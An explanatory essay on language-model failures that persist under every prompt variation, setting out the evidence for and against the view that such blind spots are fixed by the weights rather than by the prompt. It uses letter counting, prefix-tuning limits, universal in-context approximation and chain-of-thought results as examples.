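# Language model failures that persist across all prompt variations

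## What it means for a failure to survive every prompt

Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, read text and continue it. Many of their mistakes disappear when a person rewords the question. Mistakes that return under every wording, role and added instruction are context-invariant failures. Researchers disagree about what causes them, partly because "every prompt" can mean very different things. Defining it requires some knowledge of how a model gets from text to an answer.

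### From context to answer

A model reads text as tokens, which are often words or parts of words. A separate program, the tokenizer, splits the text into tokens and doesn't have to follow syllables. *SyntaxBench* (Larni, Nahed and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "undeclared", which Google's Gemma 4 receives as "unde", "cl" and "ared".

A model's context is everything it receives before it answers, including instructions, an assigned role, documents, earlier conversation and the question itself. Its weights are numbers, usually billions of them, that are set during training and determine how the model responds to any context. The weights stay fixed while people use the model, and all copies of the model share them.

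Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, lay out the step from context to next token. The model computes a score z for each token in its vocabulary, and a formula called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

p(token i) = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

T is the temperature, a setting the operator chooses. In a toy example, a customer-service model has four candidate tokens with scores of 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0. At a temperature of 1, these become probabilities of about 64, 20, 14 and 2 percent. Halving the temperature raises the top token's probability to 87 percent, and doubling it lowers that probability to 45 percent. The program then draws one token at random according to these probabilities, which is called sampling, adds it to the context and repeats the process. At temperature zero, it always takes the top token.

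A language model is a function from a context to a probability distribution over next tokens, as *The Shape of Math To Come* (2025) describes it. With fixed weights, the same context yields the same distribution every time, so the randomness comes from drawing a token from that distribution. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) adds the caveat that servers process many users' requests together, and slight numerical differences from that batching can change what one user sees.

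The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed with the earlier tokens in the context. Adding the probabilities of every text that states the right answer ("3", "three", "there are three") gives the chance of a right answer in that context. Many current models also write text to work through a question before answering, which is called thinking. When they do, the sum includes every line of thinking the model could have written before a right answer. Without retraining the model, the main way to change this chance is to change the context.

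### The definition

Take a question q with a known right answer, a set C of contexts in which to ask it, and a threshold τ. A model with weights w has a context-invariant failure on q, relative to C and τ, if

for every context c in C: P_w(right answer | c, q) < τ

A failure does not survive every prompt if the model reaches the threshold on even one of them, so the claim depends on the model's best result rather than its average. A model that is right 5 percent of the time across twenty prompts may be failing on all of them, or it may be failing on nineteen and succeeding every time on the twentieth.

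The definition mirrors one from control theory, the branch of engineering that studies how far inputs can steer a system. *GenCtrl* (Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues, 2026) calls an output reachable if some sequence of inputs from a stated set produces it. Allowing for the threshold, a failure is context-invariant if the right answer lies outside the reachable set. Whether an output is reachable depends on which inputs the set includes, so the claim that no prompt works is incomplete without a stated set of prompts.

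The threshold τ is needed because requiring that a model never answer correctly would be too strict. *Taming AI Bots* (2023) points out that a well-trained model can produce any meaningful sentence with some probability above zero, so even a model that is very bad at a question will occasionally answer it correctly. The right value of τ depends on the question. A model that guesses at random on yes-or-no questions is right half the time, so τ must be above one half for guessing to count as failing. Golsefid (2026), in *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations*, uses a relative threshold, under which a model collapses when its accuracy drops below 80 percent of its accuracy on the undisturbed problems. That works well for finding prompts that break a working ability, but it is no use when the model was wrong to begin with, which is the usual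 case here.

The set C needs a restriction too. If it could include the sentence "the word contains one a", nearly any model would copy the 1 into its answer, and no failure would qualify. In *What's the Magic Word?*, Bhargava, Looi and colleagues (2023) set aside the case where the input simply forces the output, but their experiments found a subtler version of it. They searched by computer for short strings that would make a chosen token come next, and with four tokens or fewer they made some of the least likely tokens the most likely. Such a search can target a wrong answer as well as a right one. If someone selects a string because it makes a model print "1", the string indirectly supplies the answer. A reasonable rule is that C contains only contexts that a person could have written without knowing the answer. These may include relevant facts, as long as the model still has to work something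 out from them.

A model's thinking also ends up in the context, and good thinking usually contains the answer by its last line. The rule allows this because the model wrote the thinking itself. Tools are a harder case. When a model calls a calculator, the result comes back into the context, where the model can copy it. The model chose the tool and wrote the request, but the tool did the calculation, so success here is better evidence about the whole system than about the weights.

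### A ladder of changes

The permitted changes can be roughly ordered by how much they add to the prompt. An error can persist under changes that add little and disappear under one that adds more. The right-hand column shows each change applied to the question "How many a's are in the word 'confusable'?"

| Rung | What enters the context | For the letter question |
|---|---|---|
| Rewording | the same question in other words | "How often does the letter a show up in confusable?" |
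| Assigned role | a description of who is answering | "You are a careful proofreader." |
| Added instructions | rules about the task or the reply | "Count capitals separately. Reply with a number." |
| Worked examples | similar questions with their answers | "The word banana has 3 a's." |
| Supplied facts | relevant information short of the answer | "The word is spelled c, o, n, f, u, s, a, b, l, e." |
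| Room for thinking | space to write before answering | "Go through the letters one by one, then answer." |
| Tools | a program the model can call | a Python interpreter that runs code the model writes |

The best-known question of this type is how many r's are in "strawberry", but it is no longer a good test. According to *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* (2026), the leading models answered it correctly by November 2025 when asked directly, but ChatGPT 5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini still got slight variations wrong. The paper also presents evidence that developers had trained recent models on that question.

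The "confusable" example comes from Xu and Ma (2024), in *LLM The Genius Paradox*. They asked Llama 3, a small open model from Meta, how many a's the word contains. It answered 2 both when told to reply with a number only and when left free to reply as it liked. When told to reason step by step, it spelled the word out, found one a and answered 1. The mistake is a little surprising, because *Why Do Large Language Models (LLMs) Struggle to Count Letters?* (2024) reports that the errors of eight models over 10,000 words were mostly tied to letters occurring more than once.

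Xu and Ma tested the same kind of question on 500 words, using several kinds of prompt. Across five plain wordings, OpenAI's GPT-4o scored between 82.4 and 93.4 percent and Llama 3 between 24.6 and 55.4. They also tried a longer prompt, drafted by Claude, that assigned the task and added rules about capitals and spaces. With it, GPT-4o scored 85.2 percent and Llama 3 scored 22.4, its lowest result. Worked examples helped the small open models on this task, but they hurt GPT-4o on some related ones, such as counting a word's distinct letters. Spelling out the word didn't noticeably help, whether the researchers separated the letters with dashes or entered each as a single token, which counts against the popular theory that tokens cause letter errors. Every reasoning method they tried improved on answering directly, and GPT-4o came close to 100 percent. Models specialised in code solved the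 tasks when asked to write a Python program but failed when asked for the answer directly.

In Xu and Ma's tests of Llama 3, no wording fixed the task, but one wording scored more than twice as high as another. These figures hardly support their conclusion that the failures have nothing to do with how one phrases the prompt.

They also don't show how many of the 500 words produced an error under every wording. Any word that did must have produced an error under the best wording, so the share is at most 6.6 percent (33 words) for GPT-4o and at most 44.6 percent for Llama 3. Both could be as low as zero. Most studies publish accuracy averaged over many questions, but determining whether a failure on one question is context-invariant requires the results for each question.

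Thinking also matters for much stronger models. *Reasoning about Reasoning* (2026) tested GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on problems such as finding the majority in a list. With thinking off or at its minimum, both models' accuracy fell to the level of guessing as the lists grew. With thinking on, GPT-5.2 was almost perfect, and it wrote proportionally more thinking for longer problems. Gemini also improved, but its accuracy fell to about 75 percent on longer inputs. *Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations* (2026) makes a similar comparison on counting items scattered through a passage, mostly using models that can run with thinking on or off using the same weights. Thinking kept accuracy high over a wider range of counts, but accuracy fell when large counts were combined with long passages. The proposed explanation is that each counting step has its own small chance of error. If that chance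 is 1 percent, a count of twenty is right 0.99^20 of the time, or about 82 percent.

These comparisons matter for the definition because both modes use the same weights. If an error disappears when the model thinks, the model did not simply lack the skill.

Going up the ladder does not always help. Larni and colleagues tested eight open models and found that, given four worked examples, Alibaba's Qwen3.6-27B recognised palindromes 95.2 percent of the time without thinking and 88.6 percent with it. Almost nothing they tried helped the models copy out the characters between two numbered positions in a document of a few hundred words. With four examples, the best result was 6.75 percent, from a model that was thinking, and most of the others scored zero. They advise giving such tasks to an ordinary program, which does them without error. Their models were small to medium-sized, and they used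 one fixed wording of the instructions for each task. The result therefore establishes a failure that survives examples and thinking, but they did not test it against the first three rungs.

### Errors that vary and errors that repeat

People often confuse three observations about a wrong answer: it changes with the wording, it recurs when you repeat the prompt, and it recurs whatever prompt you use.

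Sensitivity to wording is the best documented kind. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) cites a gap of 45 points between the best and worst prompt for Llama-2-70B-chat, an older Meta model. Some apparent sensitivity comes from careless scoring. *Flaw or Artifact?* (2025) tested twelve prompt templates on seven models and found that rigid scoring rules had rejected correct answers in unexpected phrasing. When a language model judged the answers by meaning, the differences between prompts shrank substantially. Golsefid also found low sensitivity in stronger models. OpenAI's o4-mini and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash held up under every level of rewording, noise and reformatting she applied to school maths problems. But if rewording no longer changes a model's answers, it can't correct the wrong ones, so a larger share of the remaining errors will persist across prompts.

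An error is self-consistent when a model gives a wrong answer with the same meaning on every sample from a single context. How much this reveals depends on the temperature. In Hydari and Iqbal's toy example, the leading token would come up ten times in a row about 1 percent of the time at a temperature of 1 and about 25 percent of the time at 0.5. At temperature zero it would come up every time, because sampling is no longer random. Even a self-consistent error may disappear when the prompt is reworded, because a new context changes the model's output distribution.

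A context-invariant failure need not produce the same wrong answer each time. The definition requires only that the right answer stay unlikely across prompts. Letter counting shows both consistent and varied wrong answers. In *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026), small Gemma and Qwen models gave the same count for almost any word, usually 1, while Llama models spread their answers nearly evenly over the possible counts. Neither pattern involves counting. A model that always answers 1 is right about "confusable", where each letter appears once, which is a reason to test a skill on many questions before crediting a model with it.

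### Two views

On the weights view, context-invariant failures are gaps left by training, and only changing the model can remove them. On the access view, most of these failures involve stored knowledge or skill that a better context could bring out.

Researchers disagree about whether letter-counting errors reflect a limit of the model or a lack of proper guidance. In *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures*, Song, Han and Goodman (2026) trace counting errors mainly to model design and how models represent text, and they expect a lasting fix to require new designs. They class counting as a fundamental failure, alongside the reversal curse, in which a model trained on "A is B" cannot infer "B is A". Xu and Ma studied the same kind of error and concluded that models have the skill but need proper guidance to use it.

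The difference matters to anyone who runs many copies of one model. Each copy can have its own role, documents and instructions, but they all share the same weights. If the weights view is right about an error, a thousand copies will all make it, and a vote among them will not remove it. If the access view is right, one copy may already have the correct answer because its context happened to elicit it, and the difficulty is identifying that answer among the other 999.

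## The case that the weights fix the blind spots

The main category in the weights view, the fundamental failure, comes from the survey by Song and colleagues. They separate tasks that a model plainly does badly from tasks that it seems to do well until the task changes slightly. A model that solves a maths problem but fails when the characters are renamed has a robustness issue. A plain failure is application-specific if it belongs to one domain, such as working out what another person believes, and fundamental if it comes from the model's design or training and appears across many kinds of task.

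The survey traces fundamental failures to several causes. Training on next-token prediction favours completing familiar patterns over working things out. Each position in a text can draw only on earlier positions, so the order of information matters whatever the training data. Training on human writing builds human biases into the weights, and later training on people's ratings can amplify them. The survey attributes counting failures to tokenization, the way models represent position, and the mix of training data. A user can't change any of these causes by rewording a question.

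Not all of these fundamental failures persist across contexts, though. Song and colleagues include framing effects, in which a model's answer changes with the wording of the question, so at least one wording may get the right answer. They also observe that a bias suppressed in one context often comes back in another. This supports the weights view better, since it would make sense if the prompt had hidden the fault without removing it. They say the root causes of some failures remain unclear, including the failure to combine facts that a model can state separately.

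### No signal, no circuit

Why couldn't a clever prompt work around these causes? The weights view answers in terms of circuits, which are groups of weights that together carry out some computation, such as finding the largest number in a list. The argument goes like this:

1. Training changes the weights only to improve predictions on the training data.
2. A circuit therefore forms only where it helps with some of those predictions.
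3. A prompt affects which circuits run and what they work on, but it can't add one.
4. If an answer needs a circuit that never formed, no prompt will produce it reliably.

Lampinen, Engelcke and colleagues (2025), in *Latent learning*, make a strong case for something close to step 2. The title comes from old experiments in which rats explored a maze while neither hungry nor thirsty. When the rats later needed food or water, they rushed to where they had earlier ignored it. Lampinen and colleagues argue that language models mostly lack this ability to learn what they don't yet need. Training on "Plato taught Aristotle" helps a model answer "Who did Plato teach?", but predicting that sentence never requires an answer to "Who taught Aristotle?". The weights may therefore never store the second answer in a usable form, even if other examples have taught the model to answer such questions.

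More data may not help much. Song and colleagues cite an argument based on Zipf's law, the pattern in which a few items are very common and most are rare. A larger collection of text will keep adding rare facts, many stated in only one direction.

The Plato example is a slight problem for the weights view, because a model can easily reverse the sentence when it appears in the context. The model has a circuit for reversing but lacks a stored route from Aristotle to Plato. Pasting in the sentence doesn't count as a repair under the definition used here, since whoever pastes it already knows the answer. But the model's success with the pasted sentence narrows the claim from a missing skill to a missing fact. Lampinen and colleagues also acknowledge studies in which models used facts from separate training documents in new ways, though usually with low accuracy.

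### Prompts as evidence about the task

Step 3 has a mathematical version. Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning*, treat a trained model as an ideal Bayesian predictor. Such a predictor starts with a probability for each task in its training and updates it as it reads:

P(task | prompt) ∝ P(prompt | task) × P(task)

If a task was in training, a long enough prompt can make the model predict almost as well as if it had known the task from the start. But no prompt can help if training gave the task zero probability, because the prompt only multiplies that probability.

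This was tested on small networks trained to predict flips of coins with every possible bias. The goal was to find a prefix, meaning material placed before the input, that would prepare the network for a particular coin or pair of coins. For a single coin that lands heads 20 percent of the time, the search found an ideal prefix only by using freely chosen vectors (lists of numbers) in place of real tokens. For an even mixture of a 20 percent coin and an 80 percent coin, no prefix tried was good enough, but retraining the weights worked.

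After seeing h heads in n flips, the ideal predictor for all coins gives the next head a probability of (h + 1)/(n + 2). That is 67 percent after one head and 92 percent after ten. If only the two coins are possible, the correct figures are 68 and 80 percent. Adding a prefix of three heads and three tails lowers the ten-head figure to 78 percent, close to the correct 80, but it also lowers the one-head figure to 56. Both coins were within the training range, so a model can be trained on every part of a task and still have no prompt that makes it do the task perfectly.

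The zero-probability case is harder to apply to a large model. Genewein and colleagues concede that nobody can easily say what counts as substantially new to a model whose training distribution is known only implicitly. Web text surely contains some letter counting, for example, so a model's failure to count letters doesn't show that the task had zero probability.

### What a prefix does to attention

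Petrov, Torr and Bibi (2023), in *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?*, looked for limits in the machinery itself. Language models of the usual type, called transformers, process text in layers, and each layer uses a mechanism called attention. For the position it is working on, attention scores the available positions, turns the scores into weightings with softmax, and outputs a weighted average of the vectors at those positions. Write e_j for the exponential of token j's score and v_j for its vector. Then

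a_j = e_j / Σ_r e_r  and  output t = Σ_j a_j v_j

Now put one prefix token in front, with exponentiated score e_0 and vector v_0. In the first layer, the prefix doesn't affect the scores or vectors of the content tokens. It only adds e_0 to the denominator. If α = e_0 / (e_0 + Σ_r e_r) is the share of attention that the prefix takes, then

new a_j = (1 − α) a_j  and  new output = α v_0 + (1 − α) t

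The prefix scales down every content token by the same factor, so their attention relative to one another stays the same. Here is a made-up example with three content tokens, using single numbers in place of vectors:

| Token | Exponentiated score | Vector | Attention without prefix | Attention with prefix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prefix | 10 | 5 | – | 0.50 |
| A | 6 | 10 | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| B | 3 | 20 | 0.30 | 0.15 |
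| C | 1 | 50 | 0.10 | 0.05 |

The output changes from 17 to 0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × 17 = 11. Token A still gets twice as much attention as token B, and no prefix can change that ratio.

The result limits a prefix most when the same prefix has to work for many questions. For a single question, someone could choose v_0 to push the output almost anywhere, but choosing it to produce the right answer amounts to supplying the answer. Across questions, v_0 stays fixed, and the question affects only its weight. Suppose a second question gave an output of 30 without the prefix. With the prefix and the same α, it gives 17.5, so the gap between the two questions' outputs shrinks from 13 to 6.5.

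Petrov and colleagues then tested prefix-tuning, in which an optimiser sets the prefix vectors directly at every layer. Every text prompt placed before a question corresponds to some such prefix, but some prefixes correspond to no text, so the optimiser has more options than a prompt writer. They trained a one-layer transformer to sort ten digits in ascending order, which it did with 91 percent accuracy. Retraining all its weights to sort in descending order gave 85 percent accuracy. Tuning a prefix for the same task gave 0 percent, because the model still attended to the smallest digits first.

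Tuned prefixes worked much better when the model already had the skill. A model trained on four tasks got each right about a quarter of the time when nothing indicated which one to do. A tuned prefix raised accuracy on the chosen task to between 90 and 98 percent. In a 40-layer model, a prefix could also combine two trained skills, sorting a list of numbers and adding one to each, with 93 percent accuracy. But it reached only 1 percent on replacing each number with the count of how often it appeared, a task closely related to letter counting.

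That failure wasn't simply due to too few adjustable numbers. When the researchers used a method called LoRA to train a small addition to the weights of a four-layer model, it scored 92 percent on the same counting task, compared with zero for a prefix with exactly as many adjustable numbers.

### Where the theorem weakens

The strict result covers a single attention layer. In the second layer, the content vectors already contain some of the prefix. Leaving aside the layers' other parts, the score between positions i and j depends on H, a matrix fixed by the weights, and expands into four terms:

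α_i α_j (v_0 H v_0) + α_j (1 − α_i)(t_i H v_0) + α_i (1 − α_j)(v_0 H t_j) + (1 − α_i)(1 − α_j)(t_i H t_j)

The third term lets the prefix favour some content tokens over others. Suppose token A originally scores 2, token B scores 1, and every α is 0.5. The last term becomes 0.5 for A and 0.25 for B. If v_0 H t_j is 0 for A and 4 for B, the third term adds nothing to A and 1 to B. The first two terms are the same for both tokens, so B now scores higher. A prefix can therefore reverse an order of attention in the second layer that it could not change in the first. It still can't change H, which governs how content tokens interact.

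These effects compound across many layers, and the failures of deeper models were found by experiment, not derived from the theorem. Petrov and colleagues leave open how far their findings apply to large models. They also say the theory doesn't necessarily cover text prompts placed after the question, since the way the model processes those prompts can depend on the question. A model's own thinking also comes after the question, so the theorem gives little reason to expect thinking to fail.

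Changing the context is also hard to separate sharply from changing the weights. In *Learning without training*, Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025) prove that context has exactly the same effect on a transformer block as a particular small change to the weights that follow attention. For example, if a layer multiplies its input by 2, and the context raises that input from 3 to 4.5, the output is 9. Removing the context and raising the multiplier to 3 would give the same output. *Equivalence of Context and Parameter Updates in Modern Transformer Blocks* (2025) extends the proof to newer designs, including the kind used in Google's Gemma models.

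This equivalence weakens the claim that prompts leave the weights alone more than it weakens the view that the weights fix the blind spots. The equivalent weight change depends on the token being processed, and the existing weights determine which changes a context can produce. The equivalence holds even for a network with random, untrained weights, so we can't conclude from it that a useful prompt exists.

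### Limits from the length of a prompt

A prompt's length limits how much it can specify. With a vocabulary of ten tokens, there are 1,000 three-token prompts but 100,000 five-token answers, so the prompts can't pick out every answer. *Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers* (2025) proves that the number of question-and-answer pairs a transformer can memorise from a prompt grows at most in proportion to the prompt's length.

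Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026) prove in *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt* that a short prompt has little effect on the later parts of a long answer, while a prompt much longer than the answer can outweigh the question. The model then tends to give the same answer to any question with the same length and last token. This could happen as in the attention example, where the outputs for the two questions would be only 0.13 apart if the prefix took 99 percent of the attention. They also prove that for some sets of questions, prompts of manageable length can't steer any transformer to every possible set of answers. They note that this doesn't conflict with proofs that prompts can compute anything, because those proofs use specially built models or freely chosen vectors.

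These limits on prompting are real, but they explain few of the failures that matter here. The impossibility result is about finding one prompt that works for a whole set of questions, whereas a context-invariant failure concerns one question at a time. And the answer to a letter-counting question is usually a single token, which even a short prompt can specify.

### What the view predicts

If a missing circuit causes an error, the error should persist under every permitted prompt, because none of them adds the circuit. Step-by-step reasoning helped GPT-4o count letters so much that a missing circuit looks like a doubtful explanation for its errors on that task. Petrov and colleagues make a bolder prediction, that a model will fail to translate into a language it has never seen even with many translated examples in the prompt. Their experiments with small sorting models are weak evidence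 for this, because large models learn a good deal about languages in general.

Every copy of the model should share the failure too, unless the documents it is given supply the missing fact. The same reasoning applies to behaviour developers don't want. Petrov and colleagues infer from successful adversarial prompts that safety training only masked unwanted skills, since a prompt could not have created them.

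If the weights fix the blind spots, lasting repair should require new training or a different design. The reversal curse offers some support for this. It affects GPT-style models, but one study cited in the survey reported that it doesn't affect BERT, an older model that learned by filling in gaps using the words on both sides. Researchers have also reduced the curse by adding reversed sentences to the training data. But as Lampinen and colleagues point out, someone has to work out in advance which questions the extra data should prepare the model to answer.

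## The case that the right context can reach almost anything

Petrov (2025), one of the researchers who proved the prefix theorem, recalls in his doctoral thesis, *Universal In-context Approximation*, that he set out to show that prompting has a fundamental limit. He looked for two functions such that no single transformer could compute both when only its prompt changed. After several failed attempts, he began to doubt that such a pair existed, and he eventually proved the opposite of what he had hoped, a result that is central to the access view.

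### A table of values in the prompt

Petrov, Torr and Bibi (2024) proved in *Prompting a Pretrained Transformer Can Be a Universal Approximator* that a single attention head, one unit of the attention mechanism, can approximate any continuous function if it gets the right prefix. The weights are fixed before the function f and the tolerance ε are chosen, and whatever the choice, some prefix keeps the model's output within ε of f(x) for every input x.

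The prefix works as a table of the function's values. It lists sample points p_1, p_2 and so on, each with the value of f at that point. The head averages those values and gives more weight to points near x:

output(x) = Σ_k exp(λ x·p_k) f(p_k) / Σ_k exp(λ x·p_k)

Inputs and sample points are vectors of length 1, so x·p_k is the cosine of the angle between them. λ sets how strongly the nearest points dominate. Say x lies 30 degrees from a point with value 10 and 60 degrees from a point with value 20. With λ = 1 the output is 14.1, and with λ = 10 it is 10.25. With enough points and a large enough λ, the output gets as close to f as desired. The prefix theorem still holds, because the input only has to attend to the prefix, and its tokens can still attend to one another.

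The proof guarantees success only with very long prefixes. The number of prefix vectors it shows to be sufficient grows as ε^−(10 + 14m + 4m²), where ε is the error and m is the dimension of the sphere the inputs lie on, which must be at least 8. At m = 8 the exponent is 378, so halving the error multiplies the sufficient length by 2^378, a number with 114 digits. Petrov notes that a better proof might reduce this length. He also argues that strings of ordinary tokens could replace the vectors, though the prefix would then be even longer. But he chose the weights by hand, ignored rounding errors, and thinks a model trained on real data is unlikely to end up with weights of this form.

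Hsu and Lai (2026) showed in *Training-Free Universal Approximation by Prompting Random Transformers* that the model doesn't have to be specially built. They took a one-layer transformer with random, untrained weights and found a suitable prefix by solving a set of linear equations. Their prefixes are also much shorter. For a function with bounded slope on an eight-dimensional space, halving the squared error takes about 32 times as many prefix vectors, ignoring logarithmic factors. However, these are freely chosen vectors, which users can't type into a chatbot.

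This is odd support for the access view, because an untrained network has no stored knowledge to bring out. Everything it gets right must come from the prefix. Whoever writes the prefix needs the function's values at points close to the question, so when the answer is already known, the prefix nearly gives it to the network.

### A program in the prompt

In *Ask, and it shall be given*, Qiu, Xu and colleagues (2024) avoid that problem by putting a procedure in the prompt. They prove that prompting is Turing-complete, meaning that one fixed transformer can carry out any calculation a computer can, given the right prompt and enough room to write.

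The prompt is a program for a simple imaginary machine with two tapes of zeros and ones. Each instruction moves along a tape, writes a digit, halts, or jumps to another instruction depending on the digit at the current position. The transformer follows the program one instruction at a time and writes down what it did. From that record it can always work out what is on the tapes and which instruction comes next. A calculation that takes t steps on a standard Turing machine takes the transformer at most on the order of t log t written steps.

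The prompt is finite and its length depends on the program, not the input, so it can't contain the answers for infinitely many possible inputs. No single length limit covers every function, since some functions need longer programs. The theorem assumes exact arithmetic and an idealised attention that uses only the top-scoring positions, and Qiu and colleagues designed the weights to execute such programs. Ordinary language models learn to follow instructions by training on text, and they follow them much less reliably.

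Still, this theorem is the more useful of the two for judging real failures. A person who knows how to count letters can write down the method without knowing how many a's a word contains.

### What writing adds

That construction needs the written record because a transformer has a fixed number of layers, and each layer can build only on the results of the layers below it. A longer input gives the model more to process in parallel but no more sequential steps. When the model writes a token, that token becomes part of the input, so the next pass can build on what the last one computed.

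Suppose someone makes twenty swaps on a shelf of five books that starts in the order ABCDE. Swapping positions 1 and 3 and then 2 and 3 gives CABDE, but the same two swaps in the opposite order give BCADE, so a model can't find the final order just by counting how often each swap occurs. An even number of swaps can reach only 60 of the 120 possible orders, so a model that counts and then guesses is right one time in 60. A model that writes out the shelf after every swap needs twenty short lines, and each line depends only on the previous line and one swap.

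Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, worked out how much a transformer gains from different amounts of writing:

| Written steps for an input of length n | What a transformer can compute |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems that circuits of fixed depth can solve |
| About log n | Slightly more at most, with no concrete problem known to benefit |
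| Proportional to n | Any process with a fixed set of states, such as the bookshelf |
| A fixed power of n | Exactly the problems that ordinary algorithms solve in polynomial time |

The positive results assume idealised attention and a small change to the usual design. The claim that a transformer can't track every such process without writing out intermediate steps depends on a standard conjecture in complexity theory.

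*Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) tested this on a task similar to the bookshelf one. Each step was one of the 60 rearrangements of five objects that an even number of swaps can produce, and the model had to give the combined result of all the steps. Small transformers that wrote the running result after every step got everything right, even with 128 steps. When the researchers replaced these running results with filler, accuracy fell to between 1.5 and 1.9 percent, which is what guessing gives. Models that wrote down only some of the intermediate results also did no better than guessing.

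Networks with 2, 4 and 8 layers kept track for about 8, 30 and 110 steps without writing anything down. A four-layer network trained for the task can therefore manage twenty steps in a single pass, so limited depth alone is a poor explanation when a much deeper model fails at twenty steps.

The results for ordinary models partly support both views. A study by He and colleagues gave Alibaba's Qwen3 models the same problem in words, describing an object that can take 60 orientations and including a table of what each rotation does. Without thinking, every model scored 3 percent or less, even with only four rotations. That failure looks like a gap in training. With thinking, Qwen3-32B scored 62 percent on four rotations and 29 percent on eight, using the same weights. Those scores are roughly what it would get if it handled each rotation correctly 86 to 89 percent of the time. Beyond eight rotations,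 no model scored above 7.5 percent, so room to write out the steps did not make the skill reliable.

Thinking seems to produce answers rather than uncover ones the model already has. On problems from AIME, an American school mathematics contest, the researchers cut off Qwen3-32B's thinking partway and made it answer. With the first quarter, half and three quarters of its thinking, the model scored 13, 33 and 60 percent. The right answer had already appeared in 16, 38 and 68 percent of those fragments. If the answers had been stored in the weights, a short stretch of thinking should have retrieved more of them. These results fit the access view better as a claim about stored skills than as one about stored answers.

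### One task behind many prompts

The theorems concern what some transformer could do. Supporters of the access view can look inside trained models for evidence that they have abilities a prompt fails to reach. In *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) compared prompts that describe a task with prompts that show examples of it. When they asked Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, for the opposites of a fixed list of words, its accuracy varied by up to a factor of four between prompts.

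They then translated the output of each attention head into the vocabulary words it promoted most strongly. Some heads produced words for the task, such as "opposite" and "reverse" for opposites, or "cities" for capitals. Other heads produced the answer itself, such as "Tokyo". Across 17 simple tasks, an average of 73 percent of the heads that produced task words were common to both kinds of prompt.

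Prompts that led to wrong answers tended to activate fewer of these heads, and more weakly. To test whether this mattered, Yang and colleagues recorded the heads' average output on successful prompts, amplified it, and inserted it while the model processed failed ones. This corrected some of the wrong answers. The average came from many different questions, so it represented the task rather than any particular answer. When the task signal was stronger, more of the answer-producing heads output the right word.

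A prompt can also trigger the wrong task. In one test, the model was supposed to name the maker of the Bluesmobile, the car from *The Blues Brothers*. The correct answer was Dodge, but the model answered "America". One of the examples in the prompt paired a missile, the Hwasong-6, with North Korea, which could be either its maker or its country. Ambiguous examples like this one weakened the heads for "maker" and strengthened the heads for "country". More examples generally help, and in 14 of the 17 tasks accuracy rose along with the number or strength of the task-naming heads.

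This is good evidence that some prompts fail even though the model has the skill needed. But it covers only part of the problem. Activating these heads recovered between 10 and 90 percent of performance, depending on the task, and most of the tasks were simple enough to name in a word. The comparison was between prompts that work and prompts that don't, and it didn't include questions that fail under every prompt. The repair was also made inside the model, so it doesn't show that any wording could produce an equally strong signal.

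### Finding the prompt

Even if a working prompt exists, it may be hard to find. Yu and colleagues proved that deciding whether any prompt of manageable length will work is NP-complete, even for a single question and answer. A proposed prompt can be checked quickly, but there is no known method that finds one quickly in every case. The proof concerns the hardest cases, so searches can still be easy in practice. Trying every prompt is infeasible, though, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10^47 prompts of just ten tokens.

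Trained models also don't always improve with longer prefixes as the theorems might suggest. Genewein and colleagues returned to their mixture of two coins, where no prefix of six vectors had been good enough, and tried prefixes of 25. The longer prefix helped only marginally in some cases and still fell short of ideal predictions, so their model was not a universal transformer of the kind the theorems show to exist.

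A defender of the access view can fairly reply that people rarely need a perfect prefix. People supply ordinary context, such as worked examples, documents and room for thinking, without knowing the answer. For example, step-by-step reasoning nearly eliminated GPT-4o's letter-counting errors.

Translation is a more striking case, because the prefix theorem paper predicted that a model would fail at a language it had never seen. Petrov describes a study in which large commercial models came close to human performance at translating Kalamang, a language with a single grammar book, when they had parts of that book in the context. Another group later found that the models made little effective use of the grammar and relied on the translated sentences. The result is therefore weaker evidence that models can learn a language by reading its grammar, but stronger evidence against the prediction,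 which was specifically about translated examples.

Petrov says he is now much more convinced of the power of prompting. He suggests that a prompt can change how a model handles individual tokens while the model still combines them using the attention patterns it learned in training. If so, new tasks would be easy to prompt for when they need no new attention pattern. This claim is narrower than universality, and it fits both his failed sorting experiments and the successes.

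### Which rung should repair which error

If the access view is right about an error, the error should disappear at some later rung of the ladder without any change to the weights. The view also predicts which rung. When the model has inferred the wrong task, clearer instructions or more examples should be enough. When it has to carry a result through many steps, rewording the prompt should help little. Thinking should help only if the model writes down the intermediate results, so filler of the same length shouldn't help.

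The hardest case so far for the access view is copying out the characters between two numbered positions. Larni and colleagues' models almost always failed at this, even with worked examples and thinking. A defender of the access view would expect a more explicit procedure to work, such as writing the text out one character at a time with a number beside each. If the models could follow that procedure and still copied the wrong characters, the weights view would explain the failure better.

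## Whether failing on every prompt tried shows that no prompt works

Nobody can test every prompt in a large set. When Larni and colleagues' models failed to copy out the characters between two positions, a defender of the access view could reply that a prompt the researchers hadn't tried would have worked. That reply is always available, so it is weak by itself. It becomes weaker as more prompts fail and as those prompts differ more from one another.

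### The rule of three

Suppose a share p of the prompts from some source, such as a program that writes them, would get the right answer. The chance that n independently drawn prompts all fail is (1 − p)^n. The largest p that still leaves a 5 percent chance of this comes from solving

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

p ≈ 3/n

If n prompts all fail, then with 95 percent confidence the share of working prompts, p, is below about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. The approximation uses the fact that ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small.

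Sixty failures put the upper bound on the share of prompts that work at 5 percent, which is weak support for a claim about every prompt. If the only kind of prompt that works makes up one in 1,000 of the source's output, sixty draws will miss it 94 percent of the time (0.999^60). About 3,000 draws are needed for a 95 percent chance of including it.

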